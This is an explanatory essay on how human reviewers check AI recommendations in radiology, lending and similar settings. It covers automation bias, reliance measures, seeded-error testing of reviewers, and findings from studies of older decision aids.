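# How people and teams review AI recommendations

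## What reviewing an AI recommendation involves

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision and require a person to check the recommendation before it takes effect. Banks do this with loan applications and hospitals with scans, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A system used this way is called a decision aid. It gives an alert, score, recommendation or draft to a person, called the reviewer, who can accept, change or reject it and who makes the final decision. Decision aids are older than present-day AI. Cockpit alarms, rule-based drug alerts and fixed statistical credit scores are conventional decision support, with a narrow task and a fixed form of output, and much of what researchers know about review comes from them.

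*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for oversight that grew from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It treats oversight as deliberate work, for which an organisation has to appoint and train people, and distinguishes three possible aims. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and overrides them. The most demanding aim is for people and AI together to do better than either alone, which the paper calls synergy and most of the literature calls complementarity. The aim affects how one judges a review. A reviewer who catches a few of the AI's errors but overturns many of its correct answers has detected errors but made the decisions worse overall.

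### One scan, from the worklist to the signature

Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an AI tool to check CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull). The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist, often in a hurry, reviews the flags, interprets the images and makes a diagnosis that guides treatment. A missed bleed delays urgent care, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight of such a tool as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For a single case, it helps to divide the reviewer's job slightly differently, into noticing the case, gathering evidence, judging the recommendation, acting and recording.

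A reviewer first has to notice a possible problem, and the tool may already influence this step. If the hospital orders its worklist by the tool's flags, the reviewer sees flagged scans before unflagged ones. An omission error, which means missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, can occur here. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give an example from driving in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, did not see the trailer either.

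The radiologist then gathers evidence from the images, earlier scans and the reason for the referral. Suppose the tool has highlighted a bright patch and given it a high score. Fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan, but so does a harmless deposit of calcium, and last year's scan would show whether the patch is old. If she doesn't open last year's scan and reports a bleed that isn't there, she makes a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. She can also make an omission error on the same scan if she studies only the highlighted patch and misses a thin bleed on the other side that the tool didn't mark.

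After opening the old scan, she still has to weigh it against the score, and she may explain the scan away because the tool has been right all week. Institutions can also explain away evidence against a system. Kahn and colleagues point to the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. The system did not use AI, but its users accepted its figures despite substantial contrary evidence, favouring the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing.

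In lending, judging a recommendation can involve adding information the model lacks as well as checking its answer. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a bank whose model predicts default from an applicant's income, credit history and loan purpose. The loan officer considers exceptional circumstances, such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship, and then approves or overrides the recommendation.

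To act on a sound judgement, a reviewer needs the authority and skill to change the output. Gaube and colleagues add that willingness, time and the burden of intervening also matter. A radiologist who doubts a flag, but has forty scans waiting and must telephone a colleague to overturn it, may sign off anyway. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

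The last step is to record what the aid recommended, what the reviewer decided and why. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in pathology, recommends explicit, documented confirmation before an AI recommendation enters the medical record. Records also allow other people to find faults that no single reviewer could see. A clinical safety officer who reads several hundred of them may discover that the tool keeps mistaking calcium for blood, and a hospital committee can then restrict its use. However, a signature is weak evidence that the reviewer paid attention. Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that factories made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

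### Trust, reliance and their failures

Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's recommendation, which an observer can count. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Few users can understand a complicated system completely, and Lee and See argued that trust guides their reliance where their understanding falls short.

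Trust is not the only reason people rely on an AI system. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), they also do so to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. A radiologist with forty scans waiting may rely on a tool she does not trust, while a colleague who trusts it may check every result because the department requires it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what reviewers did.

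Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See used the older terms misuse and disuse for roughly the same two failures. They also warned that reliance is usually a matter of degree. For example, a radiologist may accept the location of a finding but reject its score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts every output of a tool that is right 95 times in 100 does not rely on it appropriately. Her results look good, but she accepts all five errors because she does not distinguish them from the correct outputs.

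A review can produce frequent overrides without improving decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research on lending in which the majority of lenders' overrides were either no better than random or systematically favoured groups that already had an advantage. A small subset of decision-makers beat the model on both accuracy and equity, but nobody has a method for identifying them in advance. The loan officer's extra knowledge about job changes and hardship is a good reason to have a reviewer, but it doesn't guarantee that the average reviewer will use that knowledge well.

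Automation bias is using an aid's output in place of searching for and weighing information oneself. The term describes how a reviewer reached a decision, whereas over-reliance describes how the decision turned out. A radiologist who copies a tool's correct answer shows automation bias but makes no mistake, so nobody notices the bias. One who follows a wrong answer when no contrary evidence was available has over-relied without making a commission error. If a radiologist misses a bleed they would also have missed without the tool, the tool did not cause the error. The literature uses the term more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, applies it to a general tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

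Complacency, a related term from aviation, refers to poor monitoring. People are worse at detecting a system's malfunctions when automation runs the task than when they do it by hand, usually because they think the system is reliable.

### Why attention moves away from the aid

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and traced both to how people distribute attention. People with several tasks give less attention to one that a machine seems to handle well and more to those they must do themselves. In a monitoring job, complacency means that the operator looks at the automated process less often and misses its failure. With a decision aid, automation bias means that the reviewer consults fewer of the sources that could contradict the recommendation. Sometimes a reviewer looks at the contrary evidence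 but fails to take it in, so a list of the images she opened would not show that she had considered them.

Lapses in checking encourage more lapses. Most recommendations from a good aid are right, so a lapse usually has no bad consequence, and the reviewer learns that she can skip checks. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss this as learned carelessness. A highly reliable aid is therefore awkward to review, because its errors are rare and the reviewer is used to not looking for them. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor practice easily removes them.

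Reviewers can reasonably pay less attention to some of the work when they use an AI tool. A radiologist who rechecked every output as if the tool did not exist would save no time, which is part of why the hospital bought it. But she has to decide how much to check before she knows which outputs are wrong.

Most of the research links automation bias to people doing several things at once, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns AI aids in pathology, notes that researchers have also observed it in people with only one task. Competing tasks therefore cannot fully explain it, and the difficulty of verifying the output may also be a cause. A reviewer can check a highlighted patch on a scan in a moment, but a loan officer might have to redo the assessment to check a default risk computed from many variables. Findings on the effect of time pressure are conflicting. The *International AI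 Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the most influential case against assuming that a person can supervise a machine. She was writing before any of these AI tools existed, about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

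People do this monitoring badly. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore detect rare faults, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Taking over is also hard, because skill and knowledge fade without use, and operators who have not been controlling the process lack an up-to-date picture of it when they must act fast.

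Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the company asks the operator to check a computer it installed because the computer does the job better than he does. She called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time, so he can only judge, at a higher level, whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company turned to the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose answer should prevail when the two differ.

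The half-hour limit does not apply directly to the radiologist, because she makes a series of separate decisions, each with its own evidence, rather than watching a dial for hours. But she too is looking for something rare, a wrong output among many right ones. The objection about judgement is strongest where the aid is more accurate than the reviewer and both work from the same information. It is weaker where the reviewer has other information, as the loan officer does, or where a correct answer is hard to find but easy to verify. Bainbridge accepted that a person could monitor the details of a computer's decisions, but only if the computer decides by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. She also mentioned a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operator went on making the decisions himself and checking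 the computer added to his workload.

### Four ways to arrange the reviewers

In the simplest arrangement, one person reviews the recommendation alone. A radiologist, for example, looks at the scan and the tool's output, makes a decision and signs it. She should bring professional knowledge and knowledge of the patient. This arrangement is quick, and everyone knows who made the decision. However, the check depends entirely on her attention, and when she defers to the tool, the hospital in effect has no review.

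An organisation can have two people review a case in sequence. The second sees the case after the first has decided, and usually sees that decision too, as when a senior radiologist audits signed reports. The second reviewer should catch what the first missed, and the organisation can save money by sending on only a sample of cases or only the doubtful ones. But an answer that the tool proposed and a colleague approved is harder to doubt. The first reviewer may also make less effort because someone else will look, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Gaube and colleagues found a related risk when they applied their framework to hiring and wrote down the roles of two formally appointed overseers. They saw that responsibility might diffuse between the two.

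Two people can instead judge the case without seeing each other's answers. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise the case goes to arbitration, a further human decision, often by a third and more senior person. The second judgement should then be free of the first reader's influence, and disagreement becomes a useful sign that a case is hard. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10 bleeds in every 100. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same bleed about once in 100. The true figure will be higher because some bleeds are faint and everybody tends to miss those. It rises again if both readers have looked at the same AI output, because a tool that leaves a bleed unmarked can mislead them both, even if they work separately. Arbitration cannot fix this, since a case on which both readers agree and are wrong never reaches the arbitrator.

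The last arrangement is a group that discusses the case, such as a hospital's cancer board or a bank's credit committee. Discussion should bring together facts that different members hold. The surgeon may know something about the patient that the images don't show, and a member who favours the AI's recommendation has to give reasons that others can challenge. But members may settle on the first opinion they hear, which will be the AI's recommendation if the chair opens the meeting by reading it out. A group also takes several people's time for every decision, which makes it hard to justify for routine scans or small loans.

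## Measuring whether reviewers rely on the AI too much or too little

An organisation needs to know whether review improves its decisions. The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer's final decision matches the AI's recommendation. On its own, this figure doesn't measure the quality of the review. Suppose a tool is right on 95 of 100 scans and a radiologist rejects its answer on five, so her agreement rate is 95%. If she rejects the tool's five errors, all 100 of her decisions are right. If she rejects five correct answers instead, she adds five errors to the tool's own five, and only 90 of her decisions are right.

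The hospital has to know the right answer for each scan to tell these two radiologists apart. To find out whether the tool influenced them, the hospital also has to know what each would have decided without the tool.

### An example with 200 cases

Suppose the hospital tests its radiologists on 200 head scans with known diagnoses. For each scan, a radiologist records "bleed" or "no bleed", sees the tool's answer, and then makes a final decision.

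| Who was right at first | Scans | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 120 |
| Only the tool | 40 | 28 |
| Only the radiologist | 20 | 8 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 156 |

Alone, the radiologists were right on 140 scans (70%) and the tool on 160 (80%). Together they were right on 156 (78%). The tool improved the radiologists' decisions, but the hospital would have made fewer errors by accepting the tool's answers unreviewed. This fits the general finding described in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) that people using an automated aid typically perform at a level between their own unaided performance and the aid's.

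The difference comes from the 60 scans on which the radiologists and the tool first gave different answers. The radiologists overruled the tool on 20 of these, correctly on 8 and wrongly on 12, so the pair got four fewer scans right than the tool alone. Given that they correctly switched to the tool's answer on 28 scans, they would have had to keep their own answer on more than 12 of the 20 scans where only they were right to beat the tool. If they had chosen correctly every time, the pair would have scored 90%.

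The example assumes that nobody changes an answer the tool has confirmed. With open questions, people sometimes find the right answer even when neither they nor the tool had it at first. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament in which teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players answered each question before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. The teams found the right answer in 5.5% of such cases.

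### Turning the counts into rates

Researchers use several rates to summarise such results. The formulas below for the agreement rate and the switch fraction follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which studied how overestimating one's own competence affects the use of AI advice. The last two rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023).

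| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions | 180/200 = 90% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answers differed | 40/60 = 67% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 32/40 = 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | correct recommendations rejected ÷ all correct recommendations | 12/160 = 7.5% |
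| Correct switching | switches to a correct AI answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 28/40 = 70% |
| Correct holding firm | own correct answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 8/20 = 40% |

The over-reliance rate includes the 20 scans on which the radiologist and the tool made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because a person who was already wrong may not have relied on the AI.

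The same count can look small or large depending on the denominator. The 12 correct answers that the radiologists rejected are 7.5% of the tool's correct answers, but 30% of those that could have corrected a mistake. In the quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI suggestion, but 64.5% when one of the two AI systems had repeated the team's own wrong answer. The switch fraction also has two versions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines it as a share of all decisions, which would make it 20% in the radiology example. Of the 22 experiments in that review, 13 reported over-reliance, 8 under-reliance and 10 the correct-switching rate, so a reader comparing two studies has to check what each one counted.

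These rates suit decisions with distinct options. When the answer is a number, as Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, researchers can measure reliance as the weight a person gives to the AI's recommendation. The usual formula is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, the model estimates 30% and she settles on 25%, the weight she gave the advice is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it in full. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Someone who starts at 29%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and moves to 31% gets a weight of 2. Different behavior can also produce the same average. A mean of 0.5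 may come from officers who all moved halfway to the model's estimate, or from a group in which half adopted it and half ignored it. The weight also does not depend on the applicant's actual risk. If that risk was 12%, moving from 10% to 25% made the officer's estimate worse.

### Relying often enough, and on the right cases

The results from the 200 scans conflict. The pair did worse than the tool alone, which suggests the radiologists should have followed it more. Yet by the conventional count, they followed 32 wrong answers and rejected only 12 correct ones, which suggests they should have followed it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out the same problem in published experiments and trace it to a definition that mixes two abilities.

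Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two differ, which is 67% here. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Part of the person's shortfall, which they call reliance loss, comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest, discrimination loss, comes from following it the right number of times but on the wrong cases.

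Suppose the scans contained enough evidence to settle every disagreement. The ideal radiologist would then follow the tool on exactly 40 of the 60 disputed scans and score 90%. The real radiologists also followed it on 40, so their reliance loss is zero and the full shortfall of 12 percentage points is discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest gain in accuracy that combining person and AI could achieve over the better of the two alone. That gain is 10 points here, so the discrimination loss is 1.2 times the possible gain. A radiologist who followed the tool on 40 of the 60 disputed scans chosen at random would have scored about 77% on average, so the real radiologists' judgement about when to defer added little more than one point.

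If the scans contained nothing that could settle a disagreement, the best policy would be to follow the tool every time and score 80%, so a reliance of 67% would be too low. The right amount of reliance therefore depends on what evidence the reviewer has, and so does the remedy. When people misjudge the AI's reliability, Guo and colleagues suggest telling them how accurate it is. When people cannot or do not pick out the cases in which to follow it, better incentives, a better display of the information or cognitive forcing (a step that makes a person think before accepting advice) may help more.

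### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint stimulus, separates a similar pair of abilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The signal is an inaccurate or unfair output, and the overseer has to detect it among acceptable ones. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

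sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and a value of 0 is no better than chance. The criterion measures how much evidence she wants before she rejects anything. A high positive value means that she rarely rejects.

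In the example, the radiologists rejected 8 of the tool's 40 wrong answers and 12 of its 160 correct ones, so H is 0.20 and F is 0.075. Sensitivity is 0.60, which is poor, and the criterion is 1.14. Suppose a manager tells them to be more sceptical. If they become equally willing to accept and reject (a criterion of 0) but are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, they will catch about 25 of the 40 wrong answers, which would look like a success in a report that covered only errors caught. But they will also reject about 61 of the 160 correct answers, and accuracy will fall to 62%, below what they achieved with no tool.

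*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, however, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The effect of explanations on following the advice also did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. The paper therefore warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. People may instead have become slightly more willing to accept the AI's advice, which was usually right.

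### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The figure for holding firm in the example comes from only 20 scans. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 61%, which includes the 60% at which the pair would do as well as the tool, so a test of this size cannot show whether the review does harm. A tool that is right 98% of the time would make about four errors in 200 scans. An organisation can get more errors by placing known wrong recommendations among the real ones, and *Psychology of Oversight*, an undated online guide, recommends doing this and measuring how many the reviewers detect.

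The best source of seeded errors is the tool's own record. Audits, follow-up scans and complaints will have exposed some real mistakes, and the hospital can return those scans to the worklist with the tool's original output. Errors made by reversing a correct answer may be too easy to spot, because the highlighted region no longer fits the recommendation. The set should match real errors in type and severity, and it should include bleeds the tool left unmarked as well as false flags, so that the test also detects omission errors.

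A seeded error must also be one that a careful reviewer could find. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If nothing in the scan, the earlier images or the referral contradicts the tool's answer, a radiologist who accepts it has not reviewed badly. Leaving out such cases makes the test fair to reviewers, but some of the tool's real errors will be of this kind, so the catch rate will overstate the share of all errors that the review stops.

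The right answer has to come from somewhere other than the ordinary review. For a scan, it may come from later events, such as surgery or a second scan. When no later event settles the question, independent experts can judge the case without seeing the AI's output. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, did this for debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded and the court had ruled for the claimant. Three law students checked every case separately against written guidelines, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority view became the reference answer. The researchers did not treat the court's past decisions as correct, because court attorneys had about four minutes for each case. By the students' majority view, 4% of the 188 judgments had defects that should have prevented them altogether. If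 the court's decisions had been the reference answer, a reviewer who spotted one of those defects would have been marked wrong.

The test also needs correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error. Suppose one team catches 70% of the seeded errors and rejects 5% of the correct recommendations, while another catches 80% and rejects 30%. The second team catches more errors because it rejects more recommendations overall, but it is worse at telling incorrect recommendations from correct ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.4 compared with 2.2 for the first team.

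The hospital needs more seeded errors if it wants a more precise answer. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, for reviewers who catch 70% of them.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

With about 100 errors, the margin is roughly nine points on either side, enough to tell a good review from a poor one but not to detect a small improvement after training. Halving the margin takes about four times as many errors. The intervals also assume that the results are independent. If ten radiologists see ten errors each, and results from the same radiologist have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 results carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. Showing the same 20 errors to ten people produces 200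 results but tests only 20 kinds of mistake.

Gathering 100 results takes time if errors are kept rare. At one seeded error per 100 scans, the hospital needs 10,000 scans, or 25 working days for ten radiologists who each read 40 a day. Laboratory studies save time by raising the share of errors. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier of hotel reviews that was 86% accurate, but chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on eight, which gave each participant enough of both correct and incorrect advice. However, overall accuracy in such a test does not predict accuracy at work. To estimate that, one has to weight the rate for each type of case by how often that type occurs in practice. Even then the estimate may be too favourable, because people find errors more easily when errors are common.

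An organisation should also keep its test cases separate from those it used to train reviewers or design the review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply this rule to AI agents that businesses want to deploy. They use one set of cases to choose which of an agent's results should go to a person, then freeze that policy and test it on a separate set.

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder, so an announced test shows what they can do at their best rather than what they usually do. They may also reject more of everything, which raises the catch rate without making them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A secret test comes closer to ordinary behaviour but involves deceiving staff, who may trust the hospital less when they find out. *Psychology of Oversight* recommends leaving people uncertain about when tests occur. The hospital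 can tell radiologists when they join that the worklist contains some test cases, without saying which. To find out how much a warning matters, it can warn a randomly chosen half of them that a test is under way, then compare how often each half rejects wrong outputs and how often each rejects correct ones.

Even a general warning has side effects. Radiologists may learn to recognise test cases by an old date or an unfamiliar patient number. Worse, a radiologist who finds a real error may assume it is a test and not report it. The hospital therefore has to make test cases look like real ones, ask radiologists to report every suspected error and make sure that no seeded recommendation can affect a patient's treatment.

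### Cases in which the measures mislead

In many workplaces the reviewer sees the AI's answer from the start and never records a first judgement. In that case the hospital can calculate the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, but not correct switching or holding firm. As a partial substitute, it can have some radiologists, chosen at random, read the same scans without the tool. In the 200-case example, unaided radiologists would be right on 50% of the scans that the tool got wrong, and aided radiologists on 20%. On the scans that the tool got right, unaided radiologists would be right on 75% and aided radiologists on 92.5%. The comparison shows how much harm and good the tool does overall, but not which radiologists changed their minds.

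Asking reviewers for a first judgement avoids this problem but changes their behaviour, because committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing. Of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this procedure, so their results may not apply to a workplace that shows the AI's answer immediately. People may also put little effort into a first answer that has no consequences. In the quiz tournament, only the final answer earned points, so some apparent switches to the AI's answer could be teams thinking properly about the question for the first time.

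A second difficulty is that experts may disagree about the right answer. Worledge and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether the claimant had substantiated the amount owed, but kappa was only 0.50 because nearly all the cases passed and chance alone would have produced 84% agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the five requirements for which they could calculate it, so they added the third annotator.

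Mistakes in the answer key distort the results most when the AI is accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the key is wrong on a random 5%. The key will mark the AI as wrong on about 95 cases, but the AI was right in half of those. A reviewer who rejected exactly the 50 real errors would appear to have missed half of the errors marked in the key. It is therefore worth having experts recheck every case where the key and the AI's answer differ, and some where they match, because all the corrections would favour the AI if they rechecked only the differences. Dropping disputed cases makes the key more reliable, but the remaining cases are easier than those reviewers see at work.

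*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. When there is none, researchers can still measure how often people switch their answers or how much weight they give the advice, but they have no standard for calling the result over-reliance or under-reliance.

The rates so far also treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose that on the 20 scans where only the radiologist was right, the tool had missed a bleed, and that the 12 correct answers the radiologists rejected were all "no bleed". Leaving aside the scans that both got wrong, the tool alone would miss 20 bleeds, while the pair would miss 12 and raise 12 false alarms. The pair makes four more errors, but if a missed bleed is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the pair's errors total 132 units and the tool's total 200.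 The review does more good than harm whenever a missed bleed is more than one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm.

Guo and colleagues account for some errors doing more harm than others by scoring each decision by its payoff instead of counting it as right or wrong. Their method also gives little weight to a poor choice between the person's answer and the AI's when both were about equally likely to be right. The hospital still has to decide how much worse a missed bleed is than a false alarm. It should do so before the test, because anyone who already knows the results can choose a ratio that makes the review look good or bad.

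## How reliance on AI differs from reliance on older decision aids

The measures in the previous section work for any decision aid, from a cockpit alarm to a chatbot, but people may not rely on a chatbot the way they rely on an alarm. Psychologists were studying over-reliance on conventional aids long before chatbots could give advice, and their results are the baseline for deciding what is new about reliance on AI.

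### Alarms and prescribing alerts

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and the button to press for each. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

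Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed 0.18, so the aid caused nearly all of these omission errors. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the information that contradicted them was on the same screen. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68, because they did much better on the 88 events that the aid handled properly. A student who simply obeyed the aid would have got 88 right, and Skitka points out that the score of the students with the aid almost equals the aid's reliability.

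Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, which does not match the report's data. Students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which leaves 59%, and the overall average of 88.67 is consistent only with that lower figure. The 65% may have been confused with the share of wrong instructions that students followed, which is also 65%.

The other discrepancy changes the meaning of a result. The correlations indicate that students who thought the aid less reliable made fewer errors, but Skitka concludes the opposite. The questionnaire asked how often the aid had failed, and students who gave higher estimates tended to make fewer errors. For example, the correlation between a student's estimate of how often the aid gave wrong instructions and the number of wrong instructions the student followed (commission errors) is −0.44. This reading also fits the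 rest of the table, in which commission errors rose with the belief that the aid improved accuracy (0.59) and with the feeling that it had taken over responsibility for the task (0.66).

The students' doubts about the aid did little to prevent errors. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still missed events and followed wrong instructions. In a follow-up study, adding a second crew member did not reduce the errors either.

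Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested prescribing alerts of a kind that doctors see every day. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software correctly flagged this drug for three patients, gave no alerts for another three, and for the last three missed the unsafe drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The instructions warned students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert.

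| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues describe the first difference as 40.8% fewer errors, but the figure is in percentage points. Correct alerts prevented about five in six errors. The harm from wrong alerts was also large. If students behaved the same way however often the software failed, the software would reduce unsafe prescriptions overall as long as it caught more than about 41% of them. A hospital could therefore find that its alerts help on average without noticing how many errors they cause.

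The students were not treating real patients, and the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them, so the rates may not hold on a ward. But practising doctors are also susceptible. Lyell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners changed correct prescribing answers to incorrect ones after bad advice. A review by Goddard's group, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that users of older medical aids made such harmful changes at rates of 6% to 11%.

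### AI that gives a score or a category

Much medical AI has the same form as these older aids. It does one job, such as marking a region of an image or suggesting a category. The best-known experiment on reliance in radiology, by Dratsch and colleagues, used advice of this kind. Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

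| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong. But the table compares good advice only with bad advice, so the gap includes both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. The share of wrong advice was also far higher than in clinical use, as Sánchez notes, and no patient was affected. The researchers made up the ratings instead of using a real AI, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to ratings labelled "AI", but not what kinds of mistake real AI makes.

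In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model's estimate in front of them. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the first report on the experiment, explains that using a real model let the researchers see how people react to realistic errors. The researchers defined automation bias as an expert giving up a correct estimate for the model's inaccurate one, and found a rate of 7%.

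The rate at which pathologists abandoned correct estimates after seeing wrong ones from an AI model is within the 6% to 11% range for older medical aids, and *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the two as in line with each other. The comparison is rough because such rates depend on how often the aid is wrong and how often the expert was initially right, and both vary between studies. Still, it gives no reason to think that a modern image model misleads pathologists more easily than older software misled other doctors. The pathologists gave the model's estimate almost as much weight as their own. A time limit did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The more experienced pathologists relied on the model less.

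When a model is accurate, the harm can be very small compared with the benefit. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. In 477 of them (9.1%), the pathologist had been wrong without the AI and was right with it. Accuracy fell in 32 (0.6%). The 0.6% is not comparable with the results of Dratsch and colleagues, because it is a share of all diagnoses, not just those in which the AI was wrong. With about 15 corrections for every new error, a pathologist would have little reason to become suspicious of the AI.

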